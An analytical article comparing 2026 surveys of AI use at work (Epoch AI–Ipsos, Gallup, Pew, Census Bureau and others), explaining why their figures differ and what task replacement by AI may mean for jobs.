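In July 2026 Epoch AI surveyed employed adults in more detail about AI at work. The main result was again one in five, but the question and the group surveyed were different from those in March.

### The ten tasks in the July survey

Epoch AI took ten tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. It chose them by employment share to reflect common kinds of knowledge work. The tasks include analysing data, reading work documents, maintaining records, and designing computer systems or software.

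For each task, workers said whether they used AI and how much of the task it did. They also said whether AI had taken over work they used to hand to someone else, whether it saved time, and how much they edited what it produced. These questions address several gaps in the March survey, which had no list of tasks and didn't ask about time. But the July results cover only the ten tasks, and a hairdresser or roofer may do only one or two of those, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of all work AI does.

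Ipsos interviewed 1,106 employed adults between July 10 and 19 and removed three for poor data quality. The margin of error is 3.0 points for results near 50% and about 2.4 points for a result of 20%, both at the 95% confidence level. The weighting was much the same as in March, except that it didn't include party or past vote.

### Two different results of "one in five"

In July, 20% of workers said AI does most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The table compares this with the March result on task replacement.

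| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who used to do the work | The respondent | A coworker or contractor |
| How much AI must do | "Parts of your job" | Most or all of the task |
| Which tasks count | Any | Ten listed tasks |
| Base of the 20% | Employed AI users (719) | Employed adults (1,103) |
| Share of all workers | About 11–12% | 20% |

A manager who used to send sales figures to an analyst and now gives them to a chatbot would answer yes in the July survey. The same manager could have answered no in March, because they had never done the analysis themselves.

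"One in five workers" is therefore a fair description of the July result, but it doesn't mean that one in five workers lost a task to AI. If five members of a team used to send their documents to the same assistant, all five could report the change, though only the assistant would have less to do. One manager who stops using several contractors would also be a single respondent, even though several people would lose work.

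The share of all workers is higher in July than in March, even though the July survey counted a task only if AI did most or all of it. One reason may be that AI use grew between the surveys. Others may be that the July question covered a whole team's work and that people remember more when they go through a list than when they answer one general question.

A list also gives people more chances to answer yes by mistake. If 1% of workers did so on each task, independently, almost 10% would have at least one false yes:

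$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

A few careless people probably make most of the real mistakes, which would make the effect smaller. Even so, the 20% is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

Most of the 20% of workers who reported any tasks reported only a few. The most common task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). Each of the other seven tasks was reported by at most 5.3%, so the ten percentages add up to at most about 55. Dividing by 20 gives an average of at most 2.8 tasks per worker in this group.

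### How much of each task AI did

The first two results columns below give shares of the workers who do each task, and the last column gives a share of all respondents. For some results, Epoch AI gives only an upper limit of 7%.

| Task | Use AI for it | AI does most or all of it | AI took it over from a coworker or contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% | 10% | At most 5.3% |
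| Analysing data | 46% | Under 7% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | Under 7% | 5.7% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | Under 7% | 5.3% |

Of the ten tasks, software design had the highest rate of AI use among workers who do the task, and record-keeping had the lowest. But the task with the highest rate doesn't necessarily have the most AI users. For example, if 5% of workers designed software and 50% kept records, about 3% of all workers would use AI for software and more than 12% would use it for records.

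The results for data analysis look contradictory. Under 7% of the people who analyse data said AI did most or all of it, but 7.1% of all respondents, a larger group, said AI did most or all of the analysis they used to hand to someone else. Some people must have given the second answer without giving the first. They may have been thinking only of the part they used to hand over, such as one monthly chart, while still doing most of their analysis themselves. Others may have read "most or all" loosely, in which case the 20% is too high.

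For every task, most workers who used AI said AI did only part of the work. Even among the software designers who used it, only about one in six (10 out of 57) left most or all of the task to AI.

### Time saved and editing

Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. Epoch AI offers three explanations for the difference. Handing over more of a task may save more time, people who want to save time may hand over more, or AI may do most of the work mainly on tasks it's good at. A worker would save more time by giving AI a larger share of the same task only if the first explanation is right.

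About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and this share was similar whether AI did part of the task or most of it. Time savings were more common when AI did most of the task, mainly because fewer of those tasks had no change in time. By subtraction, about 46% of partly assisted tasks had no reported change, compared with 30% of those that AI mostly did. Both figures include any respondents who weren't sure.

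A task can take longer with AI because working with AI is slow, but Epoch AI points out that it may also be because AI lets workers do more of the task or do it better. For example, an employee who used to skim one competitor's report and now compares six spends more time but also produces more. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign AI to some tasks at random and check both the time taken and the quality of the results.

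Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, though only 6% were unchanged. They revised 27% more extensively and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI warns that editing is not a direct measure of quality. Someone might leave a clumsy internal note as it is but spend an hour perfecting a good draft for a client. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

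These percentages describe tasks, not people, so a worker who used AI for six tasks counts six times. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, which makes them less informative than answers from different people. If each worker reports on *m* tasks and the correlation between one worker's answers is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If each worker reports on three tasks and the answers have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.6 times what it would be with independent answers, and the confidence interval is about a quarter wider. Epoch AI allows for this by treating each worker, not each task, as the unit of sampling.

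### Employer-provided AI by occupation

Epoch AI also used the July answers about subscriptions to compare access through employers among the 469 people who had used AI for work. It divided them into five groups of occupations:

- computer, engineering and science
- management, business and arts
- sales and office work
- services
- trades, production and transport

A worker counts as having employer-provided AI even if they also pay for a subscription of their own.

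The groups contain between 49 and 207 people, and Epoch AI recommends reading their percentages as signs of large differences rather than as precise levels. If half of the smallest group had access through an employer, the 90% interval would run from about 39% to 61%. A gap between the smallest and largest groups would need to be about 16 points to be significant at the 95% level.

The groups are also broad. "Management, business and arts" includes teachers, lawyers, doctors and laboratory technicians, so its average could hide big differences between them. Some respondents, 111 in all, described their occupation in their own words. Epoch AI sorted these answers with a language model, checked the results by hand, and could place 95 of the 111.

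### The October wave

On October 9–11, Epoch AI surveyed 2,015 adults about how they felt about AI and how they used it in daily life and at work. This was the first wave of a tracker, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the core questions every month. In late November, the October wave was still the latest in Epoch AI's list of publications.

Epoch AI's documentation doesn't mention the March questions about task replacement and task creation. If the tracker includes them, readers will need to know who was asked. In October, some questions went to all employed respondents, some to everyone who had used AI in the past seven days, and some only to people in both groups. The last group is the closest to March's employed AI users. Asking all employed adults instead would lower the 20% to about 11% or 12%, even if nothing had changed at work.

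Several other changes make comparisons with March and July harder:

- **Period.** The questions now refer to the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Someone answering on a Tuesday, as some people did in March, might take "the past week" to mean the previous Monday to Friday.
- **Days of use.** The highest answer is now "5 or more days". Ipsos' March results group two to five days together and six or seven together, so October's top group falls across both.
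- **Payment.** One general question about who pays for AI at work has replaced a separate question for each service.
- **Definitions.** Respondents now read what "AI service" means at the start. The survey also defines work as anything done to earn money, including freelance jobs and running a business.
- **Missing answers.** People who skip a question stay in its base, which slightly lowers the other percentages compared with leaving them out.

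The second change is the most likely to mislead. Edelman found that near-daily use, meaning use on at least six days a week, rose from 8% to 19% between March and August. October's "5 or more days" category also includes people who used AI on five days, so adding it to the series would make use appear to rise even if nobody's habits had changed.

### Why the late-2025 poll doesn't start a trend

Epoch AI's earlier poll with Blue Rose Research, from November 25 to December 3, 2025, covered many of the same subjects. In that poll, 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini, according to Epoch AI's review of AI adoption. The news site AIgazine gives 13% for Meta AI. The March figures were 31% for ChatGPT, 21% for Gemini and 8% for Meta AI.

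Differences between the two polls explain the lower numbers for all three services better than a real loss of users over the winter. The drop for ChatGPT is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Edison Research at SSRS found that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, and a sharp fall in use just before that rise would be strange.

Blue Rose weighted its 5,660 responses to represent registered voters, who are a little more than 70% of US citizens, while the March survey represents all adults. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap. Between 55% and 57% of the voters had used AI in the past week. If voters made up about 70% of adults, the rate among other adults would have to be only about 35% to bring the overall figure down to 50%. Unregistered adults tend to be younger, and young people use AI more, so a rate that low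 is unlikely.

How the polls recruited respondents may matter more, since Blue Rose's online survey may have reached more people who spend a lot of time online. The published intervals for that poll are somewhat too narrow because Epoch AI calculated them from only the percentage and the number of respondents, ignoring unequal weights.

The questions about work differ even more, as the next table shows.

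| Survey | Published result | What counted | Base | Share of the population surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 36% | Any help from AI with work | AI users, with or without a job | About 20% of registered voters |
| March 2026 | 51% | At least as much work as personal use | Employed AI users | 18% of adults |
| July 2026 | 43% | Use at least partly for work | Employed adults | 27% of adults |

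The published results, in order, rise and then fall, but they fall and then rise when converted to shares of the population. Neither pattern is a real trend, because the March definition is the strictest of the three and would give a lower figure even if use had stayed the same.

Thanksgiving, on November 27, 2025, probably also lowered the number of people in the late-2025 poll who had used AI for work that week, because many had just had several days off. Summer holidays could have had a similar but smaller effect in July.

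Other results can't be compared. In late 2025, Epoch AI asked how many messages people had sent to chatbots, while the March survey asked on how many days they had used AI and how heavily. The late-2025 poll also asked what people had used AI for in the past week, while the March survey asked what they had ever used it for. So a higher March figure for writing, for example, wouldn't show that more people had started writing with AI.

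Even the Blue Rose polls aren't directly comparable with one another. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* asked which services people had used in the past month, not the past week. It also listed "Llama by Meta", which is a model, while the later poll listed Meta AI, which is a chatbot. Epoch AI includes the earlier results in the same download as the late-2025 ones, so a reader could easily graph them together by mistake.

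### How to tell whether two waves are comparable

Two waves are comparable if they represent the same population, recruit people in the same way, and ask the same group the same question with the same answer options. It also helps if neither falls in a holiday week. Small differences in weighting matter much less. The next table applies these conditions to some tempting comparisons.

| Comparison | Comparable? | Reason |
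|---|---|---|
| Claude use, early March and early April 2026 | Yes | Same panel and question, new respondents |
| Near-daily use, March and August 2026 | Probably | Same polling series and same threshold of six days |
| Days of use, August and October 2026 | No | October's top answer starts at five days |
| ChatGPT use, late 2025 and March 2026 | No | Different populations and recruitment |
| "One in five", March and July 2026 | No | Different questions and bases |

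If two waves are comparable, the next step is to check whether chance could explain the change. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the effective sample sizes. For near-daily use, even if the August wave had only 1,000 respondents, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. The rise of 11 points is about eight times that, so chance can't explain it.

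When a survey has several waves, it is better to estimate a trend from all of them than to compare the first with the last. To test whether Claude use was rising, Epoch AI converted the share using Claude in each of three waves to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fitted a straight line, giving more weight to the more precise waves. Each wave had new respondents, so a rising line shows a change in the population but not which people changed.

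Changes in task replacement will be harder to detect because fewer people answer the question. If a later wave put the March question to another 719 employed AI users, the share would have to move about 4 points from 20% for the change to be significant at the 95% level. Combining three such waves would lower that threshold only to about 3.4 points, because the March sample would still be small. Comparing two sets of three monthly waves would lower it to about 2.4 points, so the tracker could detect smaller changes between quarters than since March.

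## What other surveys of AI at work find

In early 2026, estimates of the share of American workers who used AI at work ranged from 13% to 55%, depending on the question. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports three Gallup figures, 13%, 28% and 50%, because Gallup asked employees how often they used AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 38%, and a household survey that the U.S. Census Bureau ran in March found 55%.

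Two slightly later surveys also give differing figures. The Real-Time Population Survey, which a group of economists runs every quarter, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. Its latest adoption rate for work is 45%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes a June poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, in which three in ten workers used AI at least weekly.

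| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Base | Question | Time frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, for Gallup | February 4–19 | 23,717 employees | How often they use AI in their role | Usual habits | 13% daily, 28% at least a few times a week, 50% at least a few times a year |
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | February 17–23 | 3,038 employed adults | Whether they "ever use" chatbots "for tasks at work" | None | 38% |
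| U.S. Census Bureau, household survey | March | Workers | Whether they have used AI for any of 11 job tasks | Ever | 55% |
| Bick and colleagues, Real-Time Population Survey | May | About 3,500 employed adults aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | None | 45% |
| Ipsos, for Groundwork | June 11–16 | 1,533 adults in the workforce, aged 18–75 | How often they use AI at work | Usual habits | About 30% at least weekly |
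| Ipsos, for Epoch AI | March 3–6 | Workers, converted from employed AI users | Whether they used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes | Past week | About 30% |

### Why the results differ so much

The surveys agree closely about daily use. Gallup found 13%. In the Census Bureau's survey, 24% of the people who had used AI at work did so every day in the previous week, which is also 13% of all workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), gives the Real-Time Population Survey's figure for November 2025 as 12%. A programmer who works with AI all day will answer yes to almost any version of the question, so the surveys differ mainly in how they count people who use AI occasionally.

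A question about the past week includes some people who use AI only occasionally. Of the workers in the Census Bureau's 55%, 70% had used AI on at least one day that week, or about 39% of all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey also found 39% for the past week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). Gallup's 28% is lower because it covers only people who normally use AI at least a few times a week. Someone who uses AI twice a month, and used it in the past week, counts in the 39% but not in the 28%.

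This may not explain the whole gap. Another 22% of the employees Gallup surveyed use AI less than a few times a week, and the total would reach 39% only if half of them used it in any given week. That rate is plausible for people who use it a few times a month, but not for those who use it a few times a year.

The results also rise as the definition of AI widens. In February, Pew asked about chatbots and got 38%, while the Real-Time Population Survey asked about generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples, and got 43%. Gallup asked about AI and got 50%. The Census Bureau gave the broadest definition, with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition, and got 55%. However, its list of 11 tasks probably also reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

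An earlier Pew result shows how much the rest of the wording can matter. In September 2025, 21% of 5,010 workers said that at least some of their work "is done with AI", according to Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025). The 38% result came from the same Pew panel five months later. Growth in use can explain only part of the difference, because use measured by the Real-Time Population Survey rose by only six points between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Many people who use a chatbot for a task at work probably wouldn't say that some of their work is done with AI.

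The type of panel seems to affect results less than one might expect. Gallup, Pew and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, although few of the people they invite take part (the cumulative response rate for Pew's February survey was 3%). The Real-Time Population Survey draws on about 15 million people who joined a commercial panel online, and pays participants about $2 per survey. It also leaves out workers over 64. Both the online panel and the age limit should raise its figures, yet its result for the past week matches the Census Bureau's.

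One reason may be that Bick and colleagues weight their sample by occupation as well as by age, education and other traits, so programmers can't be overrepresented. They also find that their survey's results on earnings and working from home are close to those of government surveys. Some errors may still cancel out. For example, volunteers may use more AI than other people, while the survey's definition excludes some of the AI the Census Bureau counts.

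Results can differ widely even between polls that use the same panel, as two polls on Ipsos' KnowledgePanel did. In June, about 30% of Groundwork's respondents said they used AI at work at least weekly. In July, 43% of Epoch AI's respondents said they had used it at least partly for work in the past week. A few percent of Groundwork's respondents were looking for jobs, too few to explain the 13-point gap. Most of the gap is probably because Groundwork asked how often people usually used AI, while Epoch AI asked about a single week.

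The surveys' dates explain little of the difference between their results. Gallup's figure for using AI at least a few times a week rose from 28% in February to 30% in the second quarter, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). It reached 32% in August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that rate, surveys three months apart should differ by only about two points.

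### Where the March survey fits

In March, about 30% of workers were work users, which is compatible with the 39% who used AI at work at all in a given week. The other 9% would be workers who used AI for work but used it more at home. Roughly a quarter of workers had used AI mostly for personal purposes, so about a third of that quarter would need to have also used it for work.

The other surveys also provide a check on the estimate that 11% or 12% of all workers reported task replacement. Among work users, 27% reported it. The Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had ever used AI at work. If that whole group reported task replacement at the 27% rate, the share of all workers would be 15%. The real share is probably lower, since occasional users have had less opportunity to hand over a task. For "one in five workers" to be right, 36% of everyone who had ever used AI at work would have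 to report task replacement, which is higher than the 27% among work users.

In March, 50% of adults reported using an AI service in a single week. In Pew's survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of all adults ever use chatbots, and about three in ten of those do so less than several times a week. The March question therefore probably counted some people who don't think of themselves as chatbot users, such as those who had only read AI summaries. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries at the top of search results, about six times the share who told Ipsos they had used Gemini in this way.

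### Tasks and hours saved

The U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for each of 11 tasks. The most common were searching for information or technical help (37% of workers), writing (32%), generating ideas (32%), interpreting, translating or summarising information (31%), and administrative tasks (27%). These figures can't be compared directly with the 20% in the Epoch AI–Ipsos survey, because they include workers who got only a little help from AI with a task.

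Epoch AI's example of task replacement is having AI summarise a document, and 31% of workers had used AI for that or something similar. Only 11% or 12% reported that AI had taken over any part of their job. So most people who have used AI this way apparently don't describe it as doing part of their job, which suggests that respondents in March didn't count every small piece of help as AI taking over a task.

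One use on Gallup's list, automation, is closer to task replacement. Kemp reports that in the second quarter, 16% of employees who used AI in their role said they used it for automation. That is about 8% of all employees, a little below the March estimate for task replacement. The two figures support each other only loosely, because "automation" may suggest a system that runs by itself, and someone who has AI write their meeting notes might not use that word.

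The Census Bureau also asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

| Answer | Share of people who used AI at work in the past week | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% | 6% |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 6% |
| One to two hours | 31% | 12% |
| Less than one hour | 25% | 10% |
| AI saved no time | 10% | 4% |
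| The work took longer with AI | 3% | 1% |

The last column covers the 39% of workers who had used AI that week. If the top group saved six hours on average, users overall saved an average of about two hours. Spread over all workers, including non-users, that is about three-quarters of an hour a week, or roughly 2% of working time.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports almost the same result from the Real-Time Population Survey, a saving of 2.2% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026. But the two surveys asked nearly the same question with similar answer choices, so their agreement doesn't confirm that people estimate the time they save accurately. If people tend to overestimate it, as they did in the experiments on simple tasks, both results are too high.

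Workers used generative AI during about 6.3% of their hours, according to the FRED Blog. Combined with the 2.2% time saving, this means that an hour of work with AI saved about 20 minutes. These figures qualify the March finding, because a fifth of employed AI users can report that AI does part of their job even though most of the country's work is done without AI. They don't show how much of the saving came from handing tasks over to AI and how much came from doing the same tasks faster.

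### "Widespread but shallow"

Bick and colleagues give the most detailed picture of who uses AI for what. Workers can't go through a list of some 2,000 tasks, so the survey asks for their occupation and then shows them the ten tasks that the O*NET database rates as most important for it. They select the tasks they do, then the ones they regularly use AI for. The results combine responses from almost 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

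Bick and colleagues describe the use of AI as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers uses AI, but only 16% of occupations have more than 70% of workers using it. Use is lower still for individual tasks. In a summary of the paper, they report that fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate above 50%, and none is above 70%.

| Task or occupation | Share using AI |
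|---|---|
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61% |
| Preparing research reports | 61% |
| Analysing data to identify trends | 58% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Driving trucks | None reported |

Task rates in the table are shares of the workers who do the task, and occupation rates are shares of everyone in the occupation. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its tasks because colleagues use AI for different things. If half the lawyers in a firm use AI only for research and the other half only for letters, every lawyer uses AI but each task has a rate of 50%.

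The result for medical secretaries shows why researchers can't predict use from what AI can do alone. A common method predicted a usage rate of 61% for them, more than three times the actual rate. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit use. Across occupations, such predictions explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use, depending on the method.

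These rates can't be compared directly with the 20%, because they come from a question about tasks that AI helps with. A data analyst who checks formulas with ChatGPT counts the same as one who leaves the whole analysis to it. The results are still consistent with a small share of workers reporting task replacement, since AI can take over tasks from people who don't use it only through a colleague or an employer's own system.

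The paper also helps explain why, in March, work users who said AI had replaced some of their tasks were much more likely than other work users to say it had created new ones. Bick and colleagues find that some workers use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work, and that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Someone who has learned to use AI for one task probably finds it easier to try it on another, whether old or new.

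### Is AI affecting my job?

The Philadelphia Fed (2026) asked 2,632 employed adults between December 23, 2025 and January 12, 2026 for an overall judgement on whether AI was affecting "my personal job and career opportunities". Of these, 27% agreed, 47% disagreed, and 26% neither agreed nor disagreed.

The 27% can't be compared with the March result, because an illustrator who has never used AI but sees fewer job openings would agree with the statement, while an accountant who has AI write one memo a month might not. Still, the answers vary by industry as one would expect if they reflected actual use. Agreement exceeded disagreement by 7 points in information, professional and business services, while disagreement exceeded agreement by 41 points in construction.

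People saw much more change elsewhere than in their own jobs. When the Philadelphia Fed asked about the job market overall, 63% agreed that AI was affecting it and 13% disagreed. Most workers judge the whole market largely from the news and other people's accounts, so the 63% is weaker evidence of what AI is doing at work than their answers about their own tasks, which they can observe.

Gallup asked about a bigger change, whether AI had transformed how work gets done at people's organisations. In February, only about one in ten employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had, although 65% said it had improved their productivity. By May, the share who strongly agreed had risen to 14%, or about 7% of all employees, since fewer than half work at such organisations. This qualifies the March finding by showing that AI can take over parts of many people's jobs before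 many of them see their workplace as transformed.

Gallup also works with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and others on a study of job quality, whose second round of results came out in October 2026. Chalfant (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28% of employees in that study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. Both figures indicate somewhat less use than Gallup's regular surveys do. The sample may explain this, because Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) includes contractors and others whom many surveys of employees leave out.

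The study covers more than 17,000 workers and rates their jobs on pay, safety, scheduling and other conditions. Of the employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have a "quality job" as the study defines it, compared with 32% of those who never use AI. This doesn't show that AI improves jobs, since well-paid office workers are more likely both to have good conditions and to use AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found a similar divide, with 54% of white-collar workers using AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

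Neither result can be compared with the 20%. Unlike the March survey, though, the job quality study surveyed more than 11,000 of the same people in both years. If Gallup also asks them about their tasks, researchers could see whether a person's job changes after they start using AI.

### What employers report

The Census Bureau has also asked employers whether AI has taken over tasks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It added questions about AI between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). An early draft, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Core with Supplemental AI Content* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024), asks whether the business used AI in the last six months to perform "tasks previously done by employees", and then whether the number of tasks was small, moderate or large.

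That is closer to Epoch AI's question about task replacement than anything in the surveys of workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) explains that the bureau made minor changes to the wording before using it and planned only one round. The winter results therefore appear to be the latest.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey answered by about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those contacted. Of the businesses using AI, 66% used it only to help employees with tasks. Among businesses where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said the number was small. Only 2% said AI had reduced employment.

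These figures seem to conflict with the ones Noah Smith cited, in which AI supplemented existing work in 44% of businesses using it and took over a task in 10%. If both sets come from the same survey, they must have different bases. Bonney and colleagues find that 91% used AI to augment tasks, alone or along with other effects. Dividing 44% by 91% gives 48%, so their percentages probably leave out the roughly half of AI-using businesses that reported no effect on tasks or didn't know. On that reading, about a fifth of the businesses with any effect on tasks had replaced some, which is a different base from those of the other "one in five" figures.

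That 10% of AI-using businesses is only about 2% of all businesses, since about 18% used AI. This is far below the 11% or 12% of workers who reported task replacement in March, but a business with three employees counts as much here as one with 30,000. Allen notes that businesses with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of the total but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56%. The share of workers at businesses that use AI is therefore higher than the 18% of businesses that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of workers at 32%.

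Allen compares the Census Bureau's survey with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's November 2025 survey of 1,032 executives, and attributes much of the difference in their results to the size of the businesses. Judging by the later figures, business size seems to explain less than half of the difference.

| Survey | Share of businesses using AI | Share of workers at businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
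| Census Bureau | 18% | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed | 69% | 78% |

The Atlanta Fed and Census Bureau surveys differ by 46 percentage points on business AI use, even when both weight businesses by their number of workers. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning, while the Census Bureau asked about use in the past two weeks. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

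The Census Bureau's respondents probably miss some of their employees' AI use. Businesses whose respondents said workers use AI for tasks employ 41% of workers. But about 39% of workers reported using AI in a single week, and 55% had used it at some time. Either almost everyone at those businesses uses AI, or many employees elsewhere use it without the respondent knowing. The second explanation is much more likely, since even among research scientists in computing the rate is below 90%.

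Because of this gap, the low share of businesses reporting replacement is consistent with the March survey. But it suggests that most of the replacement that workers described was small in scale or arranged by the workers themselves.

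## What task changes can and cannot say about jobs

A worker who hands a task to AI still has a job, and often has more time. Whether anyone ends up out of work depends on how that time is used, whether customers buy more, whether the employer changes hours or hiring, and whether new work appears elsewhere. Epoch AI didn't ask about any of this in March, but other researchers have looked for the effects in payrolls, official records and job adverts.

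### From a task to a job

Workers seem to spend most of the time that chatbots save them on more work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 Danish occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure.

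In a survey described in the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, American workers similarly expected AI to restructure many jobs rather than eliminate them on a large scale, but the share worried about losing their own job grew in 2025.

People who fill the time AI frees up with other work produce more in the same hours. If their employer can sell the extra output, it has little reason to cut jobs and may hire more people. If it can't, it may shorten hours, leave posts empty when people quit, or lay people off. Some of the people affected may find work that AI has created elsewhere.

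### A job with 10% of its hours automated

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 translators for 40 hours a week, a total of 4,000 hours, and AI takes over the work that fills 10% of those hours. The same translations now take the translators 3,600 hours. If customers order the same amount as before, the agency needs only 90 translators, or all 100 for 36 hours a week.

Now suppose that cheaper translations attract more customers. To keep the sums simple, assume that AI is free, that translators' pay is the agency's only cost, and that the agency passes on the whole saving by cutting its prices by 10%. The increase in sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 17%, and the agency needs five more translators than it started with.

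| | Fixed demand | Growing demand (elasticity of 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translations sold | Unchanged | Up 17% |
| Hours needed per week | 3,600 | About 4,220 |
| Translators needed | 90 | 105 |

For any elasticity *ε*, the number of translators is

$$100 \times 0.9^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If the elasticity is exactly 1, sales rise by 11% and the number of translators stays at 100. Most employers also have costs other than pay, which makes it harder to keep everyone. If pay were only half of the agency's costs, prices would fall by 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales would then rise by 8%, and the agency would need 97 translators.

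Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) compares the case of growing demand to the Jevons paradox. In the 1800s, greater efficiency made coal cheaper to use, and total consumption rose.

Whether a translation agency was shrinking or growing, all the translators who stayed could give a pollster the same answer, that AI now does part of their job.

The agency could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15 translators leave in a typical year, it can cut ten posts by hiring five replacements instead of 15. That two-thirds drop in hiring mostly affects people looking for a first job.

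The same arithmetic applies to the 11% or 12% of American workers who reported task replacement, about 18 to 19 million people. If AI had taken over 10% of each person's hours and demand were fixed, the lost hours would equal about 1.8 to 1.9 million full-time jobs. If it had taken over 20 minutes of each person's time a week, they would equal about 150,000. The survey results are compatible with both figures, and with no loss if demand has grown enough.

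### People a survey of workers can't reach

The March survey missed people whom AI had put out of work, as well as people whom employers would have hired if not for AI. People who were never hired couldn't report this reliably even if a pollster asked them, because applicants seldom learn why a company is hiring fewer people. The survey can also miss tasks that AI takes over when a worker leaves. If a translator retires and AI takes over the work, the remaining colleagues would answer no to the March question because they never did those tasks themselves.

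People who lose jobs to AI may also be missing from surveys of workers for longer than others who lose jobs. According to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), people displaced from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over fare worst.

Jeffrey Dixon's YouGov survey, described in Fortune, has the same gap, but it did ask about lost jobs. About 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI, and 6% said they had found one that didn't exist before AI.

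The 6% figure for new jobs seems too high, which is a reason to doubt the 3% figure for lost jobs. YouGov gave "AI data labeler" and "AI compliance specialist" as examples of new jobs, and it is hard to believe that nearly 10 million people, 6% of employed Americans, have jobs like those. Some respondents probably counted an ordinary job that now involves AI, and others may have ticked yes carelessly. If the answers about lost jobs contain the same kinds of error, the true share could be well below 3%.

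Workers fear much larger job losses than they report. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That figure measures workers' expectations, not actual job losses.

### The case that effects are small so far

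The most detailed evidence on workers who use AI comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people to each of two survey rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

Chatbot users earned more than non-users in the same occupations, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To separate this earlier gap from any effect of chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed after the release. If users' pay rose from 109 to 114 and non-users' rose from 100 to 105, for instance, both would have risen by 5, so the difference in the changes would be zero even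 though users still earned more.

The estimated effects on pay and hours were both close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The results were much the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer people or lose more workers than other workplaces.

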